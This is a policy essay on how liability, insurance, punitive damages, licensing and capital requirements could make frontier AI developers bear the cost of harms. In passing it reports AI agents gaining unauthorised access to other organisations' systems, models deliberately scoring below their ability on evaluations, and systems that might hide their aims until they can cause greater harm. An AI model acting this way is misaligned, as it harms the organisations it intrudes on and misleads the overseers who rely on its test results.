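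Anthropic may also borrow to pay the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the chipmaker Broadcom's notes would cover the rent, with interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42bn at once, it would owe about $65bn after five years.

Market values can also fall quickly without any disaster. Investors discussed a value of $2tn for Anthropic in early October 2026, but by mid-November the offering valued it at $1.1tn–1.5tn. OpenAI sought new funding at a value of $1.4tn but accepted $1.25tn. If a regulator had counted market value as a cushion against losses, that cushion would have shrunk by hundreds of billions of dollars within weeks.

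### Insurance and claims on investors' money

Insurance would add little after a catastrophe. Trout describes three common kinds of policy that could pay for harm from AI: cover for faulty technology services, for injury and property damage, and occasionally for cyber attacks. Brokers generally expect these policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as copyright claims. But Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any one event.

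Insurers have since become more cautious about ordinary AI losses too. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 American states, according to a count cited in Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer that files an exclusion does not necessarily put it in every policy. Newer policies written specifically for AI also have gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

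Anthropic warns in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Anthropic has already self-insured to some extent, meaning that it has paid for losses from its own funds. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5bn copyright settlement, so Anthropic had to pay the rest. Sellers adds that Anthropic has given indemnities, which are promises to compensate others for certain losses, with no upper limit. A large disaster could trigger many of these promises at once and add to the claims on the company's own funds.

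When a company self-insures, its owners bear the losses, so they still have a reason to take care. But unless it creates a segregated reserve, it would have to pay victims from the same money it uses for computing.

### Is $1tn already a strong enough reason for care?

The owners in the table lose the whole $1tn if the business closes, even though victims collect only $64bn. The owners' incentives are the same whether the money goes to victims, to someone else or to no one. In the earlier judgment-proof example, a $0.5bn precaution reduced the chance of a disaster by 0.8 percentage points. For owners with $1tn at stake, that precaution would reduce the expected loss by $8bn, 16 times its cost. They would take it even if no court held them liable, as long as the disaster would still ruin the business.

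Trout makes a version of this serious objection to the judgment-proof argument. He points out that the standard model counts a firm's present assets but not the future profits it could lose. The owners of a developer as valuable as Anthropic or OpenAI already have a total stake much larger than any equity requirement is likely to be.

The same future profits can also give owners a reason to hurry. Suppose the precaution delays a new model, and a rival wins some of the company's customers, reducing its market value by 1%, or $10bn. The precaution would save the owners only $8bn on average, so they would skip it. If the disaster would cause $5tn of harm, the precaution would save society $40bn on average. A higher market value does not solve this problem if the cost of delay rises with it.

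Some of the lost value would also belong to other companies. Trout warns that one developer's disaster could damage the whole industry, much as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power. If a disaster would destroy two developers worth $1tn each, the owners of the developer deciding whether to take the precaution consider only their own $1tn loss. A rival's mistake might also ruin their company however careful it is, which makes care less valuable to them.

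Finally, the owners' stake can lose most of its value before any disaster happens. Suppose growth stalls while the developer still has to pay for computing, and its shares fall from $1tn to $50bn. The $0.5bn precaution would then save the owners only $0.4bn on average, so they would skip it. Like the owners of a failing bank, they may also gamble on a recovery, for example by releasing a powerful model before testing it properly. Raising more equity would be hardest at this point, when the owners have the least reason to be careful.

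## Which AI harms would be charged to the developer at all?

Even owners with $1tn at stake have no financial reason to prevent harm that costs them nothing. A bank's bad loans reduce its equity automatically, but when an AI system harms a stranger, the developer's equity falls only if a court, regulator or contract makes it pay, or if customers leave.

Under American accounting rules, a company deducts a legal claim from its equity only once a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, which can take years. A developer could therefore report a large equity cushion long after causing harm that will wipe it out, much as Silicon Valley Bank reported strong capital ratios while its bonds were losing value.

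### From harm to loss

Victims who want compensation from a developer have to get through five steps:

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | An intruder copies files and damages nothing |
| Attribution | Somebody traces the harm to one developer's system | Several companies' models could have done it |
| Liability | The law holds the developer responsible | The developer took all the usual precautions |
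| Proof of damages | Victims show how much they lost | The loss is real but hard to price |
| Collection | The developer pays | Secured lenders take most of its assets |

Required equity helps only with collecting what the developer owes. Suppose a $100bn disaster has a 90% chance of getting through each of the first three steps, and victims can prove 90% of their losses. The developer then has a 73% chance of owing $90bn, or $65.6bn on average. In the earlier example, the $0.5bn precaution was worth taking if a disaster would cost the owners at least $62.5bn on average. With only a 73% chance of owing anything, they would need about $86bn at stake to take it.

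If each of those figures were 85% instead of 90%, the average bill would be only $52bn, and liability alone would not justify the precaution at any level of equity.

### The intrusions of 2026

Several times in 2026, developers' own AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. In June, an OpenAI agent collecting public health data opened private files on an Australian government portal. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access during tests run by an outside partner, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026).

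The Australian case shows how much detection and attribution can depend on the developer. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until August and told the government in September, through a public email inbox (HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents and would welcome a legal duty to report them (ČT24, *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*).

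A developer that must pay for every incident it finds has a reason to look less carefully. An Australian government review therefore recommended compulsory reporting within a fixed time. Companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties. The opinion article in The Korea Times suggests another remedy: independent audits of developers' safety controls, modelled on the audits of financial controls that American law has required since 2002.

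The Australian case also failed at the liability step. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the review would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. The federal police, however, said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia plans a new regulator with the power to impose large penalties, and is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent serious harm by an AI system. The government expects to put a bill to parliament in 2027.

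Even if the law had been clear, damages might have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, and Albanese called the intrusion minor. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament and described new safeguards.

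Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in San Francisco on 29 September. Hugging Face did not bring the suit. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It says the incident harmed it by forcing it to spend resources informing regulators and the public (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). That harm is much less direct than the cost to Hugging Face of investigating the break-in and repairing its systems.

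LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other companies' systems without permission, and to make OpenAI change how it develops AI. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than compensation for one break-in. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit.

News reports of these incidents don't mention OpenAI or Anthropic paying damages or fines, or a court ordering them to, though a private settlement might never become public. OpenAI did choose to bear some costs by holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model over security concerns. But the size of such a cost depends on how the company chooses to respond to an incident, and has little to do with how much harm the victims suffered.

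Anthropic's tests involved an outside partner, and when several companies share the blame for a harm, how much the developer pays can depend on state law. Suppose a court finds a developer 60% responsible for $10m of harm and a testing company 40% responsible, and the testing company has only $1m. In some American states, victims can collect the full $10m from the developer, which must then try to recover the testing company's share. In others, they can collect only $6m from the developer and $1m from the testing company.

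### Negligence and strict liability

American victims of an AI accident would mostly have to prove that the developer's negligence caused their injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts judge negligence too narrowly. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy car or should have made the trip at all. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer had run the usual safety tests, but probably not whether it should have waited for better ones to exist.

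If the usual tests are inadequate, a developer can pass all of them and still leave victims to bear the harm. Weil therefore wants courts to treat developing frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The developer would then be strictly liable, however careful it had been.

Courts may not agree, because the category covers activities that are uncommon and remain very risky even when people take care. Few companies train frontier models, but hundreds of millions of people use them, so a developer could argue that AI is now too common to qualify.

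Strict liability could also stop some worthwhile products. Weil replies that if a product's benefits exceed its risks, the developer can cover the liability by charging customers more. This works less well when many of the benefits go to people who pay nothing. Suppose a model would bring society $10bn of benefits and $3bn of expected harm, but its developer can earn only $2bn from it. A developer liable for all the harm would not release the model, even though society would gain a net $7bn.

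The obstacle to recovering money from a developer depends on the kind of harm:

| Harm | Main obstacle under American law |
|---|---|
| A customer loses money because of a faulty answer | The contract may limit the developer's liability |
| A criminal uses a model to defraud people | Victims must show that the developer should have prevented it |
| An agent breaks into another company's systems | The provable loss may be small |
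| False stories spread before an election | No individual has a claim |
| A disaster kills a million people | The damages exceed the developer's assets |

Weil accepts that strict liability would not help with misinformation, or with other harm that reaches people through a long chain of causes. For example, a company might publish research that helps its competitors catch up, and the leading developers might then release their next models too hastily. People harmed by those models could not realistically sue the company that published the research.

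Public warnings about AI do not protect a developer from claims by people its products harm. Anthropic's share prospectus describes catastrophic risks, which limits its liability for misleading investors, according to the law professor John Coffee in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Liability for a dangerous product is separate, and the warnings might even help victims in court by showing that the company foresaw the danger.

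### Laws that widen or narrow liability

Since January 2026, California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has not let companies sued over an AI system that they developed, modified or used escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Victims still have to prove their case.

The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people have to prove that a product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the company was negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one too hard to prove. The directive compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a company like Hugging Face could not claim under it.

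Other proposals would narrow liability. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, in April 2026. As introduced, it would protect frontier AI developers from liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1bn of property damage. A developer would qualify for this protection if it had published its safety plans and reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

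Under such a rule, a developer could owe $900m for a disaster that did $900m of damage and nothing for one that did $2bn. The shield would cover the losses that a capital requirement is supposed to make owners bear. Required equity would still give owners a reason to avoid recklessness, but liability would give them no reason to take further precautions.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies approved by the state certify developers. A certified developer would have a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Published accounts conflict on what became of the bill.

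Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, oppose broad protections of this kind. Courts already treat following good practice as evidence of reasonable care, and a shield would make it a complete defence. Suppose the law requires reports and audits that cost $10m, but not the $0.5bn precaution. A protected developer would pay the $10m, and liability would give it no reason to spend the $0.5bn.

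In 2024, when California was considering the AI safety bill SB 1047, Anthropic suggested a narrower rule than strict liability. A developer would share liability for an actual catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objects that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, so best practice may not be good enough. He also objects to waiting for an actual catastrophe before imposing liability, because there may be nobody left to sue or be sued.

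### Harm that nobody can pay for afterwards

Noncompensable harm is harm that cannot be paid for afterwards, because it exceeds all available funds or leaves no working court or claimant. Human extinction is the extreme case. A disaster that killed a million people could also be noncompensable, even if the courts still worked. American regulators value the prevention of one death at roughly $10m, which would put the loss at $10tn. Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares are together worth about a quarter of that, and would be worth much less after the disaster.

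In the October 2026 Common Dreams opinion article that criticised Anthropic's computing contracts, the economist Jeffrey Sachs (named as the author in a later Common Dreams news story, *Naomi Klein and Illana Glaser Have a Message*) describes limited liability as a privilege that governments grant on the assumption that someone will insure, regulate or otherwise compensate for the harm companies do. Insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all depend on payment after the event. Sachs argues that if nobody can pay after a catastrophe, only regulation beforehand can work.

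Sachs proposes that Congress require frontier developers to obtain a federal licence before they sell shares to the public. Companies that are already listed would need one too. The licence would require independent evaluation before a model's release and would let the government halt training or deployment regardless of the developer's computing contracts. America has allowed private nuclear power only under federal licence since 1954. Sachs would still require insurance and compensation funds.

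His argument is convincing about compensation but overstated about deterrence. The fear of losing their company can deter owners whether or not victims are paid, but the owners' loss stops growing once the company is worthless. Owners with $1tn at stake would pay up to $100m to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that ruined them. They would pay the same whether the disaster did $1tn or $10tn of harm, although removing the risk of a $10tn disaster would be worth $1bn to society.

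### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risks when something smaller goes wrong. Ordinary damages compensate victims for harm they suffered. Courts can add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct, and Weil would use them to charge a developer for harm that could easily have happened but did not. He describes this in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* as bringing forward liability for the catastrophe and spreading it across cases in which victims can still collect.

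Suppose releasing a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people. If each death is valued at $10m, the expected harm is $1bn. The release also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a smaller accident that does $5m of damage and reveals the same danger. If a court would add $10bn of punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected liability rises by $1bn, the same as the expected harm from the disaster.

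Suppose the developer can spend $0.3bn to halve both chances. Without punitive damages, the precaution saves owners with $1tn at stake about $0.05bn on average, nearly all of it from the lower risk of ruin, so they skip it. Punitive damages raise the average saving by $0.5bn, so the owners take the precaution.

In general, the punitive damages have to equal the harm from the catastrophe divided by the number of near misses expected for each catastrophe. There are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe in this example. If there are fewer, each has to carry a larger share of the bill, and the developer may be unable to pay it:

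| Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive damages needed for $10tn of harm | Largest harm covered if a developer can pay $10bn |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10bn | $10tn |
| 100 | $100bn | $1tn |
| 10 | $1tn | $100bn |

Weil uses the same ratios of 1,000 and 10 to show where his proposal works and where it fails. He puts the limit of current insurance policies at around $10bn. More equity would let a developer pay more, so a capital requirement could help deter even harm that nobody could compensate. For example, a developer able to pay $100bn could cover the necessary damages even if there were only 100 near misses per catastrophe.

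The table depends on how many near misses precede each catastrophe, and nobody knows that number because no catastrophe has happened. The intrusions of 2026 do suggest that agents misbehave visibly before they cause one. But the most dangerous systems could give the fewest warnings because, as Weil points out, an AI system that understood its situation might hide its aims until it could achieve something much larger.

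Developers could also reduce lawsuits without reducing the danger, for example by fixing a visible fault but not its cause. Weil would therefore impose the largest punitive damages where preventing the smaller accident would also have done the most to prevent a catastrophe.

Proving the size of the risk would be hard. One expert might tell the jury that the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, and another that it was 1 in a million. In the example, the second estimate would cut the punitive damages from $10bn to $0.1bn. The jury would also have to judge what the developer should have known before release, without being too swayed by the accident that followed.

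Weil thinks large jury errors are acceptable as long as awards are right on average, because developers respond to the damages they expect. That is true only if developers can pay the largest awards. If a jury is equally likely to award $1bn or $19bn, the average award is $10bn. But a developer with $10bn would pay $5.5bn on average, just over half that.

Current American law is a bigger obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a developer that took ordinary care would owe none. A legislature could change that rule, but not the limits the Supreme Court has found in the Constitution. In 2003 the Court said that punitive damages significantly more than nine times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. Nine times the $5m in the example is $45m, less than half a percent of the $10bn required.

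The US Supreme Court has sometimes considered potential harm when reviewing punitive damages. In 1993 it upheld $10m in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in 2007 it held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, a group that would include nearly everyone killed in an AI catastrophe.

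Punitive damages also require a successful lawsuit. If Hugging Face decided not to sue, a court could not award it any, however dangerous OpenAI's test had been. Weil's proposal would make such lawsuits more common, since a victim with a $5m claim might hope to win billions.

### Should developers need a licence?

Licensing would avoid several of these problems, because a regulator could stop a dangerous project without waiting for an accident, a plaintiff or a jury. But the regulator would have to judge the danger before anything had gone wrong, with even less evidence than a jury has after a near miss.

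Weil doubts that regulators could write adequate rules. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that nobody has comparable methods for AI systems more powerful than today's. Developers know the most about their own systems, and liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Liability also does not require prior agreement on the size of the risk, because a developer whose products prove harmless pays little.

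Sachs replies to this kind of objection that licensing made medicines, aviation and nuclear power safer without destroying those industries, but Weil thinks regulation almost entirely stifled nuclear power in America. Medicines may be the closest comparison for AI, because regulators often approve a drug without fully understanding how it works. They rely on trials that can harm only a limited number of people. It is unclear how to run a similar trial of an AI system that might behave well until it had a chance to cause a disaster.

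Weil and Sachs disagree less than this suggests. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI models before release, as they do medicines. Sachs supports licensing developers but also wants them to be liable for harm.

A licence that covered only the release of new models would have missed some of the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Claude models entered other organisations' systems, also during tests. Sachs would let the government halt training as well as deployment, but the government would also need authority over developers' internal tests. Weil says that a law setting safety rules should state that it does not replace liability, because judges sometimes decide that regulation has displaced the right to sue.

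## How would a capital requirement for AI developers work?

Under a capital requirement, a regulator could let an AI project go ahead once its owners had put up enough money, and leave the choice of precautions to them. A regulator that licenses AI developers has to judge which projects are safe enough. Few people have tried to design a capital requirement for AI, and the main attempts borrow from the Basel III banking standards.

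### A reserve based on token revenue

In 2026 a former investment-bank trader who now researches explainable AI proposed that frontier developers hold capital equal to a percentage of their token revenue. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and developers charge many customers by the token. The percentage would depend on how capable a model is and how well anyone can verify its safety.

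Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65bn a year by the end of July. The table shows how much capital the company would need if all of that were token revenue from models in a single tier.

| Type of model | Formal proof of its outputs | Share of token revenue | Amount on $65bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised, with restricted uses | More than 80% | 1–3% | $0.7bn–2bn |
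| General frontier model, audited by outsiders | Partial | 5–10% | $3.3bn–6.5bn |
| Highly capable, with reasoning nobody can verify | Little or none | 20–35% or more | $13bn–23bn |

A formal proof shows mathematically that an output obeys a stated rule. The trader accepts that such proofs alone do not make a model safe, and would combine them with other tests. He offers the percentages only as an illustration.

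Even $23bn is well below the $62.5bn that owners in the opening example needed to have at stake before they would pay for the $0.5bn precaution. With $23bn at stake, the precaution would save them less than $0.2bn on average. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about 700 times the largest sum in the table.

The trader says banks place capital at the central bank in case a risk goes wrong. This confuses equity with a reserve, so it is unclear which he wants developers to have. If he means a reserve, Anthropic could fund it from the $131.8bn of cash and short-term investments it had in September, and its owners would have no more to lose than before.

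He prefers his rule to insurance because insurance mainly pays after an accident, whereas developers would have to hold capital beforehand. He also thinks premiums would respond to new information only if investors could trade the risk of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend). That market would need sellers of protection, and he doubts there would be any. He overstates the difference, since insurers also collect premiums beforehand and can raise them at renewal without a market in the risk. He expects that developers would not voluntarily save up for fines, because idle money lowers the return on equity.

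The trader relies on the stock market to change how developers behave. Investors would value a developer less if its models needed more capital, so the developer would try to make its models easier to verify. But a developer owns the money in its reserve and earns interest on it. Suppose each dollar costs 2% a year more to raise than it earns in the reserve. If better verification cut Anthropic's requirement from 20% of revenue to 10%, the reserve would shrink by $6.5bn, saving the company $0.13bn a year. The rule would give Anthropic no reason to spend more than that on verification.

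In the online discussion of the proposal, one reader objected that banks need capital because they lend and their losses threaten the economy directly, whereas the main worries about AI are extinction and lost livelihoods. The trader agreed that these matter more than financial losses, but replied that money is the part of the problem policymakers can control. No reserve could compensate for extinction, as the reader suggested. But financial guarantees can affect the behaviour of companies that aren't lenders, as they did with the Texas oil wells.

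A bigger weakness is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. If a developer halved its prices and sold the same number of tokens, its requirement would halve even though its models would be just as dangerous. A developer earns no token revenue from models it gives away or is still testing. Models can be dangerous even during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

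### Mehta's safety buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) addresses that last gap by focusing on the systems developers use internally. The paper adapts six features of Basel III, including risk-weighted buffers, but none of its versions is a capital requirement. Its buffers consist of more testing and independent audits, isolation from networks, limits on the tools a model can use, and a slower release. A developer might have to spend more on safety, but it would not have to set aside money for victims or increase its equity.

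Three scores determine the size of the buffers:

- Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the computing used to train the model by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Cumulative red-team hours count the time experts have spent trying to make the model fail. Hours count for more if the experts are independent and have good access.
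- The alignment robustness score measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to mislead it or give it long tasks.

For example, two models use the same amount of computing and both score 0.8 for autonomy. If one scores 0.5 for reach and the other 0.05, the first has ten times the compute-at-risk. An hour of testing by someone who can examine a model's internal workings might count in full, while an hour through the public interface might count as 0.2 of an hour. Mehta describes these access weights as placeholders.

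Controls would also tighten when AI capabilities were advancing quickly across the industry, just as Basel's extra capital buffer rises during a credit boom. The strictest controls would apply to developers whose failure could endanger the whole sector.

A regulator could in principle use the scores to set an amount of capital, but would need to change them first. Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems of the day. If a rival released a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, an unchanged model's autonomy score could fall from 0.8 to 0.4, halving its compute-at-risk. A relative score may help a regulator see which models stand out, but the unchanged model's victims would need as much compensation as before.

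Mehta also explains where the comparison with banks fails. A model's capabilities do not appear in accounts that an auditor could check. No market continually prices the danger a developer poses to others. (Anthropic has since listed its shares, but their price mainly reflects expected profits.) A central bank can lend to a bank in trouble, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a misaligned system has spread.

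### Can capital absorb harm from AI?

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, argue that there is no equivalent of bank capital for AI agents. They say capital works for banks because losses are sums of money, a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever it arises, and a bank can make up a financial loss later. But if an AI agent leaks private records, no payment can make them private again.

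They would therefore replace capital with containment, such as human review, narrow permissions and ways of undoing an agent's actions. They conclude that only prevention works for irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that a reviewer cannot catch the irreversible action in time, so it does not cover cases where a reviewer can.

This argument is a stronger objection to using capital to repair harm than to using it as a deterrent. A developer that would lose $10bn for leaking medical records has a reason to protect them, even though the $10bn would not undo the leak. Courts also routinely put a rough price on injuries and lost privacy. Nagaraj and Lee themselves find that organisations with connected systems spend too little on prevention because some of the benefit goes to others. Making these organisations pay for the harm they spread would reduce this underspending.

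### Minimum assets for autonomous systems

An older idea would require the AI system itself to have assets. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving advanced robots a form of legal personality, which could let people sue a robot as they can sue a company. The robot would need its own money to pay damages. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) says software agents would likewise need assets that a court could seize.

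*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls such a fund a "digital peculium", after the property that a Roman slave could manage and creditors could claim against. An agent might have to register a certain amount of capital, or have insurance, before it could operate.

Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018) compares a fund of this kind to minimum capital for companies, but objects that making an AI agent a separate legal person would protect manufacturers and users as a company protects its shareholders. Suppose an agent with $1m of its own causes $50m of harm. If victims can sue only the agent, they lose $49m and its developer loses at most the $1m. The developer would have less reason to take care than if the agent were not a legal person. The article prefers compulsory insurance.

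An agent might also escape its debts by copying itself and obtaining a new identity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares this to a "phoenix company", which takes over the business of an indebted company and leaves the debts behind.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that the European Union has since dropped electronic personality, along with a proposed directive on AI liability. Keeping the developer liable avoids the problem of the $1m agent, but the developer may not be able to pay either. Kovac (2021) warned that if AI develops in ways its designers did not intend, the judgment-proof problem could weaken the incentives of the people and companies already responsible for it. A capital minimum for the developer addresses that problem more directly than one for each agent.

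### Choosing what to require

A developer with little debt could meet the capital ratio required of banks even after paying most of its equity out to shareholders. A capital requirement for AI developers therefore has to be a sum of money based on the harm they could cause.

The regulator could require a developer to hold part of that sum in a segregated reserve that only victims could claim. In the earlier example of a developer that closed after causing $500bn of harm, the victims collected about $64bn. If $23bn of its cash had been in such a reserve, they would have collected about $70bn, a gain of only $6bn, because most of that cash would have gone to them anyway. The reserve would help much more if the developer would otherwise have spent the $23bn before the disaster, for example on computing while its sales were falling.

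The regulator would also have to decide what counts towards the equity requirement, since much of what a developer owns could lose its value in the disaster that the equity is meant to cover:

| Item | Reasonable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term government bonds | Count in full | They should keep their value |
| AI computers | Count a fraction | Their resale price may collapse if the whole industry is in trouble |
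| Software and expected profits | Exclude | They may be worthless if the business closes |
| Convertible loans | Count only if they must turn into shares before victims claim | Otherwise the lenders compete with the victims |
| Guarantee from a parent company | Count only if the parent could pay after an AI disaster | The parent may depend on the same business |

Excluding software and expected profits would remove most of a developer's market value from the calculation.

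### Paying out the reserve

If claims exceed the reserve, someone has to decide who gets paid. Suppose victims claim $100bn from a $20bn reserve. Paying in order of arrival would cover the first fifth of claims in full and leave nothing for the rest. Paying everyone 20 cents on the dollar would be fairer, but the administrator would have to wait until it knew the total claims. It could pay five or ten cents immediately and the remainder later.

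The law would also have to protect the reserve from other claims. If regulators could take fines from it, or lenders and suppliers could reach it in bankruptcy, less would remain for victims. A developer should normally pay small claims from its other funds, so that a series of copyright settlements does not empty the reserve before a disaster.

Waiting for a final court judgment protects developers from false claims but could delay payment for years. An alternative is to release some of the money when an independent body finds that a developer's system caused, say, at least $1bn of damage. That body would need the power to inspect the developer's records, because determining whether the system caused the damage might otherwise take as long as a trial.

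Once the reserve has paid out, the developer is below its requirement. If it must stop operating until it refills the reserve, it may have no income to refill it with. Basel III avoids this problem by letting banks use their conservation buffer but limiting their dividends and bonuses when they do. A similar rule could let a developer keep serving customers with models the regulator considers safe, but bar it from training new ones or paying its shareholders.

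### Before training or before release?

A capital requirement that began at release would not cover accidents during testing, and a rule based on token revenue has the same gap. Before training, however, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do, so the regulator would have to base the requirement on something it can measure in advance, such as the planned amount of computing.

A capital requirement could use the thresholds in Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for compulsory safety testing (Quartz, 2026). The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations if their developer has more than $500m of AI revenue or spends more than $1bn a year on AI research. The spending threshold would cover a well-funded developer that has not sold anything yet. A small company that had obtained a powerful model cheaply might still be exempt, though it would be among the least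 able to pay for a disaster.

The requirement could also rise in stages. For example, a developer might need $5bn of loss-absorbing equity before a large training run, $20bn before giving the model access to the internet, and $60bn before release. The regulator should set the later amounts before training begins. Otherwise, a developer that had already spent $10bn on a model would press for a lower figure, and the regulator might hesitate to make it abandon the investment.

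The obligation would also have to outlast the product. A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. If the owners could withdraw their money when sales ended, nothing would be left to pay for harm that people later caused with those copies.

### Safety evaluations as risk weights

A regulator might vary the requirement with a model's results in safety evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. A bank's risk weights also adjust its capital requirement for risk, but the weight for mortgages is based on the record of past defaults. An evaluation might show that a model breaks into 30% of test networks without showing how likely the model is to cause $100bn of harm once people use it.

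A capital requirement would need measurement methods, thresholds and assessors, much of which does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a regulatory framework that OpenAI proposed and finds these parts far less developed than the rest. Other financial schemes need them too. For example, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes an independent index of developers' safety practices, comparable to a credit rating, to set how much each developer would pay to investors who agreed to cover catastrophes.

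Banks reported lower risks when this reduced their capital requirements, and developers would have the same incentive. Tests can also understate risk if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Mehta cites research in which frontier models deliberately scored below their real ability. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests it is given. If it behaves the same way in normal use, a regulator can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. But the result is almost no evidence about normal use if the model recognised the tests. Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 could be far too high for a model that people use millions of times a day.

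Mehta would copy a Basel rule against gaming, which requires a bank's risk-weighted assets under its own models to be at least 72.5% of the figure under the standard method. If a developer's own scores implied a requirement of $10bn and a standard table implied $20bn, a similar floor would raise the requirement to $14.5bn. Mehta would also let outsiders audit the scores, and would increase the buffers of a developer that tested too little. These measures limit how far a developer can depart from the standard table, but they cannot correct errors in the table.

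The table would also go out of date. According to an article in Lawfare, rules calibrated for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. The Basel Committee completed its main revisions to Basel III in 2017, but the American version was still not final in December 2026. Developers release new models every few months, and an existing model can become more dangerous as soon as its developer connects it to a payment system. Mehta would therefore recalculate a model's score whenever the model's reach changed.

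Nagaraj and Lee identify another error that a simple score could introduce. An attack on an AI agent can make a harmful action more likely and also increase its reach, so multiplying the average probability by the average harm can understate the expected loss. Suppose that on nine days out of ten an agent has a 1% chance of causing $1m of harm, and on the tenth day an attacker raises this to an 11% chance of $11m. The average probability is 2% and the average harm is $2m, so multiplying them gives an expected loss of $40,000 a day. The true figure is $130,000, because the high probability and the large harm occur on the same day. Mehta's compute-at-risk multiplies separate estimates of autonomy and reach, so it could be wrong for a similar reason.

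The same problem arises when one model serves many customers. If 100 companies each face a possible $1bn loss and the losses are unrelated, the formula that insurers use to combine risks gives a total requirement of $10bn. If all 100 companies use one model with the same fault, they could lose $100bn together.

Experts will still disagree about the absolute probability of a disaster. A regulator could partly avoid this dispute by using evaluations only to compare developers. Suppose a legislature decides that the industry needs $200bn of loss-absorbing equity, and three developers have risk scores of 1, 2 and 5. Their shares would be $25bn, $50bn and $125bn. The legislature would still have to choose the $200bn total, and the developers would argue over their scores, but nobody would have to decide whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000.

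Letting evaluations raise a requirement would also be safer than letting them lower it. A model that breaks into a protected network during a test has shown it can, while one that fails may have hidden its ability. For example, every covered developer might need at least $20bn of capital, and another $20bn if independent testers found a specified dangerous capability. The developer could not choose the testers, since it would have reason to pick those least likely to find anything.

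### Losses that arrive without warning

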